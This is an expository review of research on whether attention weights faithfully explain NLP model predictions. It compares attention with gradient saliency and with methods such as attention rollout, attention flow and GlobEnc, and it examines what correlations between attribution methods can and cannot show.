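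In another test, they froze the attention weights at equal values for every word and retrained the models. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They concluded that these datasets cannot settle the question, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". That excludes the most striking figure in the table, the correlation of 0.08 on 20 Newsgroups, but does not explain the rest. On diabetes, where equal weights lowered F1 by seven points, the correlation was still only 0.38 to 0.47.

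Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, provide more cases in which the model needs attention. They used patients' notes to predict outcomes such as death within a year or readmission to hospital. Adding attention to an LSTM raised the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.74 to 0.83 for mortality and from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission. Yet for the LSTM, the Kendall correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 over the five tasks, compared with 0.55 to 0.89 for a model without a recurrent encoder, so useful attention weights can evidently disagree with gradients.

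*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) offers a different explanation for the low correlations. It argues that when a model reads a single text, attention acts as a gate on each hidden vector and should not count as attention. The argument doesn't apply to tasks with two texts, such as a story and a question, so if gating were the main cause, correlations should be higher on those tasks. But in Jain and Wallace's results, gradients and attention correlate at 0.17 to 0.30 on the question-answering datasets, lower than on nearly all the single-text ones.

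Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether a trained LSTM's attention weights are useful to a second model. They imposed the weights on a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own weights, and 0.404 with equal weights. The LSTM's attention therefore carries information about which words predict the label. But the test doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words for its own predictions.

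### Removing what the model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith, working independently of Jain and Wallace, compared attention with gradients without treating either as the standard. They trained classifiers with five or ten classes on questions and on reviews of films, products and businesses. For each text, they set attention weights to zero one after another, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and counted how many removals it took to change the model's decision. A good ranking should put the decisive items early. They tried four orders: by attention weight, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, by the product of the two, and at random.

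Attention usually did better than the random order but worse than the gradient. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. The product often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient. In models without an encoder, where each vector represents a single word, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

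These gradients are taken with respect to attention weights, so the experiment does not directly test gradient saliency on words. The test also suits gradients, since multiplying a weight by its gradient roughly estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero. Serrano and Smith say they don't regard gradients as a gold standard. They only have to show that some other ranking regularly finds a smaller decisive set. That is a stronger objection to attention than a low correlation, because the number of removals shows which ranking did worse.

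The results without an encoder also support an explanation that Jain and Wallace proposed for their own figures. A BiLSTM spreads information about each word over many hidden vectors. Each attention weight applies to one of these vectors, although the heatmap displays it over a word. The gradient is computed back through all of these vectors to the word itself. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing scores for hidden vectors with scores for words.

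Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, avoided this mismatch by examining only the hidden vectors. They used most of Jain and Wallace's datasets and replaced gradients with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They grouped the vectors by attention rank, with the highest-weighted vector from each text in the first group, and estimated how much each group revealed about the model's output. For BiLSTMs with additive attention, the type of model used for the figures in the table, groups with higher attention consistently revealed more. Changing the reference thus turned an unfavourable result into a favourable one. But the estimate pools vectors from a whole dataset, so it can't show whether attention picks out the right words in one review. Mutual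 information also measures statistical association, and a vector can be informative about an output that it did little to produce.

### How attention enters the gradient

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the relation exactly for a small transformer with one layer. With a single attention head, the output is

f = Σₜ αₜcₜ

where cₜ is the amount that token t contributes for each unit of attention it receives. This amount depends on the token's embedding and on the output layer, and it may be negative. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding eₜ can be written

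∇f = αₜ[u + (cₜ − f)r]

The vectors u and r are the same for every token. The first term describes how a change in the embedding alters the token's contribution. The second describes how that change alters the attention the token receives. More attention raises the output if the token contributes more than average.

The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, so some correlation with gradients is built in. Cutting the gradient at the attention module, as Jain and Wallace did, removes the second term and leaves αₜu. The L2 norm of this gradient ranks the tokens exactly as attention does, so the correlation is 1. Its dot product with the embedding is αₜcₜ, the token's actual share of the output, which can rank the tokens quite differently. For example, if "a" has an attention weight of 0.4 and contributes 0.1 per unit of attention, while "waste" has a weight of 0.1 and contributes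 −3, attention ranks "a" higher. But "waste" has the larger share of the output in magnitude, at −0.3 compared with 0.04.

Jain and Wallace's averaging model has nearly the same structure, so its correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification tasks follow partly from the mathematics of the model. In the BiLSTM, a word's gradient sums its effects on the hidden vectors at every position, each multiplied by the attention weight at that position. A word that receives almost no attention can therefore have a large gradient if it affects the hidden vectors of neighbouring words that receive more.

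Lopardo and colleagues conclude that attention leaves out something gradients include, which is what the model does with a token after attending to it. Readers can check this in the one-layer model against the formula for the output, without assuming that gradients are correct. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the relation may not hold in deeper models. They also expect attention averaged over heads to correlate with the mean and the L1 norm of the gradient, but not with the L2 norm. With one head, however, αₜ multiplies all three.

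### Attention in large language models

A further difficulty is that transformers with many layers have no single set of attention weights to accept or reject. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when one language model can stand in for another, found that attention rollout was almost uncorrelated with the mean or the maximum of the attention weights, with r² no higher than 0.054. A low correlation with gradients for one way of combining the weights is therefore little evidence against another.

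Recent papers mostly treat the weak correlations as a reason to intervene on the model. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake speech, judges that later work refined Jain and Wallace's claim without overturning it. The study describes a model component that consistently drew attention even though removing it lowered the error rate. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original debate concerned classifiers. It reports experiments on text generators such as LLaMA, in which 16 to 24 per cent of the attention is shifted to see whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted.

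Intervention tests can also disagree with each other. *ICE* (2026) reports that attention's success rate in a removal test of Llama-3.2 was 86.4 per cent when words were deleted and 42.6 per cent when they were replaced with retrieved text. Chance is 50 per cent. For a Qwen model on the same dataset, the two rates were almost identical.

### What a low correlation can show

Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, and ask "why we wouldn't use those measures in the first place". If gradients are accurate enough to judge attention, a developer can use them instead. If they are not, a disagreement between the two is not evidence against attention.

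Jain and Wallace partly anticipate this. They write that they don't mean to imply that gradients and leave-one-out are "necessarily ideal" or "should be considered 'ground truth'". They claim that consistently poor agreement with several such measures should give practitioners pause. They also admit that how high the correlation should be is subjective.

Even without a ground truth, Kendall's τ gives a lower bound on the combined error rates of attention and gradients. If a text has one true ranking of its words, with no ties, then exactly one method is wrong whenever the two put a pair of words in opposite orders. With a τ of 0.40, they disagree on 30 per cent of pairs, so their error rates add up to at least 30 per cent. On 20 Newsgroups, where τ is 0.08, the error rates add up to at least 46 per cent. In both cases, the errors on these pairs could all come from attention, all come from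 gradients, or be split between them.

A high correlation between two methods does not show that either is accurate, because they can share any amount of error. If τ is 0.90, the methods disagree on only 5 per cent of pairs, but both could be wrong about half of the pairs they agree on. A low correlation does prove that at least one method is wrong, provided both are meant to rank the same thing. Chaszczewicz notes that judging a method by its agreement with another assumes that the other is nearly ideal, an assumption that Neely and colleagues reject.

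Blaming attention for the disagreement therefore requires other evidence, such as Serrano and Smith's removal experiments for recurrent classifiers or the missing factor cₜ for one-layer transformers. The correlation alone does show that, on models like these BiLSTMs, a developer who displays attention as a convenient substitute for gradient saliency will often give users a substantially different ranking, whichever of the two is closer to the truth.

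## Supporting new attribution methods by their agreement with gradients

Jain and Wallace treated low correlations with gradients as evidence against attention weights. In 2020, other researchers began to cite high correlations in support of new methods. They used much the same reference scores and correlation coefficients, but designers could now aim for a higher correlation and use it to choose between versions of their method.

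### Attention rollout and attention flow

Because information mixes from layer to layer, Abnar and Zuidema tried to trace attention in the upper layers back to the input tokens. A transformer layer adds the result of attention to the vectors that entered the layer, an arrangement called a residual connection. If W is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads, and V holds the vectors that enter, the result is V + WV, or (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row of weights add up to one again:

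A = 0.5W + 0.5I

This treats every position as keeping half of its own content and taking the other half from wherever it attends.

Attention rollout multiplies these adjusted tables from the first layer to the last. It treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. The weight of a path through the network is therefore the product of the weights along it, and a token's score is the sum over all the paths from that token to CLS. Here are adjusted weights for an invented model with two layers and three tokens:

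| Position receiving information | From CLS | From "waste" | From "time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS, layer 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| CLS, layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "waste", layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "time", layer 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rollout gives "waste" a score of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38. The same calculation gives "time" 0.31. The raw weights in layer 2, before the adjustment for the residual connection, are 0.2 on "waste" and 0.8 on "time". Rollout reverses this order because half the content of the vector at "time" came from "waste" in layer 1.

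Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as limits on how much each connection can carry. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and CLS. A path can carry no more than its lowest-capacity connection allows, and paths that share a connection also share its capacity. In the example, "waste" and "time" both score 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4, or 0.7. Abnar and Zuidema saw a similar tendency in real models, where flow spread its scores over a set of important tokens and rollout picked out fewer. Flow also takes more computation. They estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

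For their main experiment, they trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key", while "cabinets" is a distraction. The model was right 96 per cent of the time. They then took the attention scores of CLS at each layer and computed their Spearman correlation with blank-out scores and with input gradients, averaged over 2,000 sentences:

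| Method and reference | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, blank-out | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout, blank-out | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow, blank-out | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Raw attention, gradients | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, gradients | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
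| Flow, gradients | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In layer 6, where the classifier reads the CLS vector, both new methods agree with both references better than raw attention does. But the raw weights of layer 1 do almost as well as rollout does after six layers, at 0.69 against 0.71 for blank-out and 0.53 against 0.54 for gradients, without any multiplication. The results are a good reason not to read explanations from raw attention in the middle and upper layers, but a weaker reason to prefer rollout to the first layer's weights. Flow agrees with gradients better than those weights do, but with blank-out only slightly better.

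The choice of reference also affects how good the methods look. Every figure for rollout and flow is at least 0.09 lower with gradients than with blank-out.

The verb task allows a check of attributions without a reference method, because the subject of the sentence determines the right answer. Abnar and Zuidema make this check only in a few individual examples. In one, which the model classified correctly, the subject was "article" and a misleading noun, "systems", came after it. Rollout and flow each gave relatively high scores to both nouns.

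On a DistilBERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, the correlations with gradients were close to zero. In the top layer they were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. These are averages over 100 sentences, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so each has a standard error of about 0.02. Abnar and Zuidema call all three correlations very low and the new methods slightly better. They also warn that the approach rests on many simplifying assumptions. In text generators, where each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, rollout and flow will favour the beginning of the text unless the researcher corrects for this.

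### Changing the model's attention

Another response to Jain and Wallace was to change the model rather than the method of reading attention. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argue that attention weights mean little in an LSTM because its hidden vectors resemble one another. A weighted average of nearly identical vectors is much the same whatever the weights are. They measured the resemblance by the average cosine between each hidden vector and the mean of all of them, which is 1 if every vector points in the same direction. This average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 tasks.

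They therefore added this average to the training loss to make the model keep its hidden vectors apart. The resulting Diversity LSTM was about as accurate as the original on most tasks, and its vectors were far less alike. They then compared both models' attention weights with gradients. By their figures, the correlation rose by an average of 65 per cent in relative terms. Two tasks that started very low inflate that average. The correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.70 on one of the bAbI question-answering tasks, and from 0.19 to 0.58 on detecting paraphrased questions. The median rise is about 31 per cent. In absolute terms, the average correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.76. On SNLI it fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

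These are Pearson correlations. Mohankumar and colleagues rejected Kendall's τ, which Jain and Wallace had used, because the order of the lowest-ranked words makes it very noisy. The change of coefficient alone may make attention look much better. On 20 Newsgroups, their unmodified LSTM has a correlation of 0.72 with gradients, whereas Jain and Wallace reported a τ of 0.08 to 0.13 for a BiLSTM. The models aren't identical, but the difference is larger than nearly any improvement from the new training method. Agreement also mostly improves when measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of scores, where lower is better. For the drug-reaction tweets, however, the divergence rose from 0.08 to 0.12 even though the Pearson correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.80.

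The rise in the correlation is unsurprising, because the more each hidden vector describes its own word, the closer the model comes to the one-layer case that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, in which a word's attention weight multiplies its whole gradient. The rise does suggest that the new training tied the vectors more closely to their words, as intended. Mohankumar and colleagues also ran tests that don't use gradients. In the Diversity LSTM, removing hidden vectors in order of attention changed the decision sooner, and shuffling the attention weights changed the output more. The model also gave about 54 per cent more attention, in relative terms, to short sets of words sufficient for the prediction. These results support their claim better than the correlations do.

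Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, applied the same test to a different modification and got a mostly unfavourable result. Sparse attention replaces the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list of highlighted words. They trained BiLSTMs and small transformers on IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups, and computed Kendall's τ-b between attention and the L2 norm of the gradient:

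| Model and dataset | Ordinary attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The correlation with gradients fell in four of the six cases, while the correlation with leave-one-out fell in three and rose in three. When Meister and colleagues varied how sparse the attention was on IMDB, sparser attention tended to correlate less with both references. They concede that these references are not the ground truth, but still take the trend as a sign that sparsity may make attention less faithful.

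Ties could produce some of that trend. Suppose sparse attention leaves ten non-zero weights in a review of 179 words. The other 169 words are tied at zero, so 14,196 of the 15,931 word pairs are ties. Even if attention orders every remaining pair as gradients do, τ-b cannot exceed √(1,735/15,931), or about 0.33. This ceiling falls as attention becomes sparser, whether or not the highlighted words are the right ones.

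Zero weights have the opposite effect when the comparison uses hidden vectors instead of words. In the BiLSTMs, the correlation between attention and the gradients of hidden vectors rose from about 0.8 with ordinary attention to 0.97 or 0.98 with sparse attention. A hidden vector with a weight of zero adds nothing to the output, and a tiny change to it normally leaves the weight at zero. Its gradient is therefore zero too, and the two rankings share most of their ties. Meister and colleagues conclude that sparse attention may identify the influential hidden vectors without identifying the influential words.

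### How GlobEnc builds its scores

GlobEnc, the method of Modarressi and colleagues, uses rollout but replaces the attention weights with a fuller account of what happens in each layer. It builds on an idea from Goro Kobayashi and colleagues, who pointed out that an attention weight measures how strongly a position draws on a vector but not how large that vector is. For example, a separator token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.3, while a word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 3 contributes twice as much.

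In each head h, the model transforms the vector xⱼ at position j into fₕ(xⱼ) and multiplies it by the attention weight αₕ that position i gives to position j. The total contribution of j to i is

zᵢ←ⱼ = Σₕ αₕ fₕ(xⱼ)

and the norm-based score is the L2 norm of this vector. GlobEnc then follows the contributions through the rest of the layer:

1. The residual connection adds position i's own vector xᵢ to its contribution to itself. Rollout assumes that this accounts for half of the result, but GlobEnc uses the actual vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues had found that a position's own vector usually far outweighs what it receives from the others.
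2. The first layer normalisation subtracts from each vector the mean of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation s, and multiplies each number by a learned weight γ. For a given position, s and γ are the same whichever token a contribution comes from, so GlobEnc can apply the step to each contribution separately.
3. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector. Because this network is nonlinear, its output doesn't split into one part per token, and GlobEnc leaves it out.
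4. A second residual connection and a second layer normalisation complete the layer. The standard deviation in this normalisation depends on the feed-forward network's output, which is the only way that the network affects the scores.

The L2 norms of the resulting contributions form one table per layer. GlobEnc multiplies these tables as rollout does, but without giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one half, and uses the CLS row of the final product as the token scores.

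GlobEnc multiplies norms, so it counts two contributions in full even when they point in opposite directions and cancel in the model. It also stops at the final CLS vector, before the classifier's output layer, so it gives a text the same scores for every class. In a task with three labels, saliency may rank the tokens differently for each label, while GlobEnc gives only one ranking to compare with all three.

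### GlobEnc's correlations with saliency

Modarressi and colleagues trained BERT on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), judging entailment between sentences (MNLI) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). They chose the L2 norm of the gradient–embedding product as the reference because earlier studies had found gradient × input more faithful than other kinds of saliency. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation for each version of the method. All the versions, including the one that uses only attention weights, multiply their tables across the layers.

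| What the layer tables include | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, fixed half for the residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, residual share taken from GlobEnc | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, fixed half for the residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms and actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
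| Norms, residual and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Norms, residual and both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

On SST-2, replacing weights with norms raises the correlation from −0.11 to 0.44, and adding the actual residual raises it to 0.73. Adding the first normalisation lowers it to −0.21, and adding the second raises it to 0.77. The complete method's correlation is only 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of the version without either normalisation. The gains are larger for some other models. For ELECTRA, which is trained with a different objective from BERT, the correlation rises from 0.54 to 0.64 on SST-2 and from 0.54 to 0.68 on MNLI. For the larger version of BERT, it rises from 0.77 to 0.83 on SST-2. The complete method has the highest correlation for all three models on all three tasks.

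Modarressi and colleagues conclude that GlobEnc's attributions are "faithful and meaningful". Their results directly support the narrower claim that GlobEnc usually orders tokens much as one variant of saliency does. Later masking experiments provide evidence on whether this agreement makes the scores faithful.

The correlations behind these averages also vary across sentences. GlobEnc's correlation on SST-2 has a standard deviation of 0.12, so values of 0.65 and 0.89 are both ordinary. On HateXplain, its mean is 0.72 and its standard deviation is 0.17. For attention weights on SST-2, the standard deviation is 0.26, close to the 0.23 expected by chance for unrelated rankings of twenty tokens.

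The second row of the table shows Abnar and Zuidema's original rollout. Its correlation of −0.24 on SST-2 looks inconsistent with the small positive value they reported for the same dataset. In their footnote on the differences between the two experiments, Modarressi and colleagues give the earlier result as 0.14 and point out that this is still far below GlobEnc's. In Abnar and Zuidema's own table, 0.14 is the figure for flow, and rollout has 0.13. The change of sign matters much more than this small discrepancy. Both the model and the saliency formula changed between the experiments, so we can't tell from these two papers which change turned a weak positive correlation negative.

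### The drop after the first normalisation

The fall from 0.73 to −0.21 needs an explanation, because a method that includes more of the model's computation should describe the model better. Modarressi and colleagues found that, in each of the two normalisations, a few of the 768 learned weights γ lie at least three standard deviations from the mean. The outlying weights of the first normalisation correlate strongly and negatively with those of the second, so the second tends to shrink the dimensions that the first enlarges. The researchers suspect that the outliers distort the norms after the first normalisation and that the second partly cancels the distortion.

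A made-up two-dimensional example, ignoring the mean and standard deviation, shows how this could reverse a ranking. Suppose two tokens contribute the vectors (1, 1) and (0.2, 1.8). Their lengths are 1.41 and 1.81, so the second token ranks higher. If the first normalisation has weights of 5 and 1, the vectors become (5, 1) and (1, 1.8), with lengths 5.10 and 2.06, and the first token ranks higher. If the second normalisation has weights of 0.2 and 1, it restores the original vectors and the original order.

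According to this explanation, a vector's length is a poor measure of its influence when the model is about to rescale it. The explanation is consistent with the weights, but its authors present it as speculation. Resetting the outlying weights and recomputing the scores would be a more direct test.

They checked whether the drop came from multiplying the tables across layers. As a reference for a single layer, they adapted a score called hidden token attribution. It takes the derivatives of each vector leaving a layer with respect to each vector entering it, multiplies them by the entering vector, and reduces the result to one number. In BERT, each pair of positions has 768 × 768 derivatives, nearly 590,000, which is why the calculation took 2 hours, compared with 5 seconds for the attention-based methods. The version with only the first normalisation agreed with this reference clearly less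 well than the other two. The problem therefore appears within single layers, before the tables are multiplied.

This check is also relevant to GlobEnc's omission of the feed-forward network, because the derivatives pass through that network. However, hidden token attribution is a form of gradient × input, so comparing against it can't reveal an error that all gradient scores share.

Multiplying the layers' tables together raises GlobEnc's correlation with saliency on SST-2 from 0.41, for the last layer's table alone, to 0.77 for the product of all twelve. In the first layer, where CLS draws mostly on itself, the correlation is −0.47. The product's correlation reaches 0.74 by layer 6 and then hardly changes. Modarressi and colleagues infer that BERT identifies the decisive tokens in its first few layers and makes only minor adjustments afterwards. But the arithmetic of rollout could also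 produce this plateau. Each multiplication replaces a position's scores with a weighted mixture of all the positions' scores from the layer below, and once those scores have become similar, mixing them again changes little.

### Why norm-based scores resemble gradients

Part of the agreement between norms and saliency follows from the way both are calculated. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) give the argument for one attention layer in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. A head multiplies the vector x at one position by a matrix M and the attention weight α, then adds the result to another position. If the attention weights stay fixed, the derivative of that result with respect to x is αM. Multiplying the derivative by x gives αMx, the head's contribution. The norm-based score is the length of this vector, so in this simple case it is a kind of gradient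 × input.

The same reasoning extends to the other parts of GlobEnc. A residual connection adds its input unchanged, and layer normalisation is linear when the standard deviation is held fixed, so the chain rule treats both in the same way as GlobEnc. Each correctly added part therefore brings GlobEnc closer to a gradient calculation with the attention weights held fixed and the feed-forward networks left out. Its correlation with gradient × input should rise as these parts are added, even if gradient × input were a poor guide to what the model uses.

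Maiorca and colleagues tested their own approximation in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each token, they averaged the norm-weighted attention it receives over all later positions and all heads. They compared this average with the size of the derivatives of every output logit at those positions with respect to the token's embedding. This gradient measure covers a token's influence on all the model's predictions together, whereas ordinary saliency covers its influence on one. Over 85 documents, the mean Spearman correlation was 0.635, or 0.534 without the norms.

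Two precautions make these figures easier to interpret than the earlier ones. Maiorca and colleagues removed the effect of token position before computing the correlation, since two methods can agree merely because both favour the beginning or end of a document. They also correlated the attention scores of one document with the derivatives of another, which gave 0.022. They claim only that attention is an "empirically validated approximation" to the derivatives, and correlation with the derivatives is the right test of that claim.

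Another of their results complicates the use of such correlations as evidence about a particular model. The language models Mamba and RWKV-4 have no attention mechanism, yet their gradient scores agree with the average attention scores of other models about as well as a transformer's gradient scores do. This is presumably because some words in a text are influential for almost any language model. Such words may also account for some of the correlation between a method's scores and saliency in the same model. A researcher could estimate how much by also correlating the scores with saliency from a different model on the same text. The experiments on rollout and GlobEnc lack this control.

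### The comparison in recent work

Later papers still use the correlations from 2020 and 2022 to support claims about these methods, sometimes in stronger words than the original papers used. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, introduces attention flow by citing its higher correlation with gradient-based and ablation-based scores, but adds that attention may not be able to identify explanations. Liu and colleagues write that rollout and flow produce "more faithful" scores than plain attention weights. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) shortens prompts using token attribution scores from GlobEnc and a successor, DecompX, and describes both as state of the art. If GlobEnc ranks tokens incorrectly, *FrugalPrompt* could remove words that the language model needs.

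Norm-based methods must be adapted before they can be applied to newer models. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) had to derive a new decomposition for LLaMA and Qwen, because existing decompositions covered only BERT-style models and depended closely on their structure. GlobEnc's correlations for BERT and ELECTRA don't show how well a new decomposition like this works.

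In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) used the same design with a different reference. They examined systems that transcribe or translate speech, in which cross-attention links each word of the output to moments in the recording. To compute the reference, they hid parts of the recording at random, 20,000 times, and measured how much the prediction changed. This took about 27 hours for the smallest model, while running the model and extracting its attention took two and a half minutes, so a reliable substitute would be valuable.

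With attention averaged over layers, the Pearson correlations were between 0.49 and 0.63 for the two larger models. Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention accounts for "only 49-63%" of the input's relevance, which treats the coefficient as a percentage. The usual measure of how much variation one set of scores explains in another is the square of the coefficient. Here that is 24 to 40 per cent, so "half explanation" overstates their result.

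Their study does avoid a weakness of the earlier ones by also testing the reference. They deleted the moments that each method ranked highest and measured how fast the transcription deteriorated, on a scale where 100 is the best score. The reference scored 91.3 at full resolution and 52.9 after they reduced it to the resolution of attention. Attention scored 41.2. These results support the choice of reference and the conclusion that attention is the poorer explanation. They also show that much of the reference's advantage comes from detail that attention cannot represent.

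Other recent papers treat gradients as baselines rather than as the standard. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes the L1 norm of the gradient among its baselines and scores every method partly by how far the log-probability of the output drops when the five highest-ranked sources are removed. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) includes both gradient norms and gradient × input in its comparison, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* includes gradient × input. Such comparisons can show that a new method is better than saliency, whereas a correlation with saliency is highest when the method reproduces saliency, and it treats any improvement as an error.

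## How far attribution methods agree with one another

Whether a correlation of 0.4 with gradient saliency is low depends on how strongly established methods usually correlate with one another. Neely and colleagues measured this in *Order in the Court* and expanded the study in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They found far weaker correlations for a transformer than for a BiLSTM.

### Five methods on two models

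Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other methods:

- LIME hides random sets of tokens, runs the model on each altered text and fits a linear model to the outputs. A token's weight in the linear model is its score.
- Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline, here a text of padding tokens, to the real text.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the real text with those on the baseline and passes the differences back to the tokens.
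- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP estimate Shapley values. A token's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over every order in which the tokens could join the text. Grad-SHAP adapts Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP adapts DeepLIFT.

They trained Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM and a DistilBERT classifier three times each, from different random starting points. For attention, they used the raw weights of the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT. Two of the five datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, contain film reviews. The other three, MNLI, SNLI and Quora, contain pairs of texts; the task in Quora is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. For each trained model, they explained 500 test examples and computed Kendall's τ over all the tokens.

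Their averages leave out Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, because each of those pairs shares an algorithm. Averaging their published figures by dataset in the same way gives:

| Dataset | BiLSTM, five methods with one another | BiLSTM, attention with the five | DistilBERT, five methods with one another | DistilBERT, rollout with the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
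| IMDb | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| MNLI | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Quora | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The mean τ of 0.43 corresponds to two methods ranking 71 per cent of token pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.11 corresponds to 55 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The methods agree much more on film reviews than on pairs of texts when applied to the BiLSTM, but they agree poorly in every case on DistilBERT.

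The contrast is largest for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, whose mean τ on SST-2 is 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. The standard deviation across sentences for DistilBERT is 0.19, slightly above the 0.16 expected by chance for unrelated rankings of twenty tokens. Agreement falls less between methods that share an algorithm. On the same dataset, τ drops from 0.97 to 0.50 for Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, and from 0.87 to 0.45 for DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP.

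These levels affect how we should read attention's low correlations. On the BiLSTM's film reviews, attention agrees with the other methods less than they agree with one another, but on SNLI it agrees with them slightly more. On DistilBERT, rollout agrees with the other methods at least as well as they agree with one another on every dataset. Ranking the six methods on DistilBERT by agreement, excluding pairs that share an algorithm, would put rollout first.

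GlobEnc's Spearman correlation of 0.77 with gradient × input on SST-2 looks very high by comparison. For normally distributed scores, it corresponds to a τ of about 0.57. On DistilBERT, only pairs of methods that share an algorithm came near this, with mean τ values between 0.39 and 0.60. The comparison is rough because the GlobEnc experiment used BERT and a different gradient score, but the high correlation fits the mathematical argument that GlobEnc is partly a gradient calculation.

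### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. They looked instead at the top-ranked features, usually the first five to ten, and at the order and signs of those features.

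Krishna and colleagues based two measures on these habits. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position. They applied both to an LSTM that classifies news texts by topic, with k set to 11, a quarter of the average text. The plain gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61, or between six and seven of the eleven words, compared with about 0.25 for random selections. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which Krishna and colleagues describe as severe disagreement. But rank agreement can be zero even when two methods select nearly the same words. If one method puts a new word first and moves the other method's first ten words down one place, feature agreement is 0.91 and rank agreement is zero.

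They also showed 25 people, most of them experienced with such methods, conflicting explanations of a network that predicts reoffending from seven facts about a defendant. In 86 per cent of the responses about how to resolve a conflict, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When they chose a method, it was often KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking features. Yet on the news texts, KernelSHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME.

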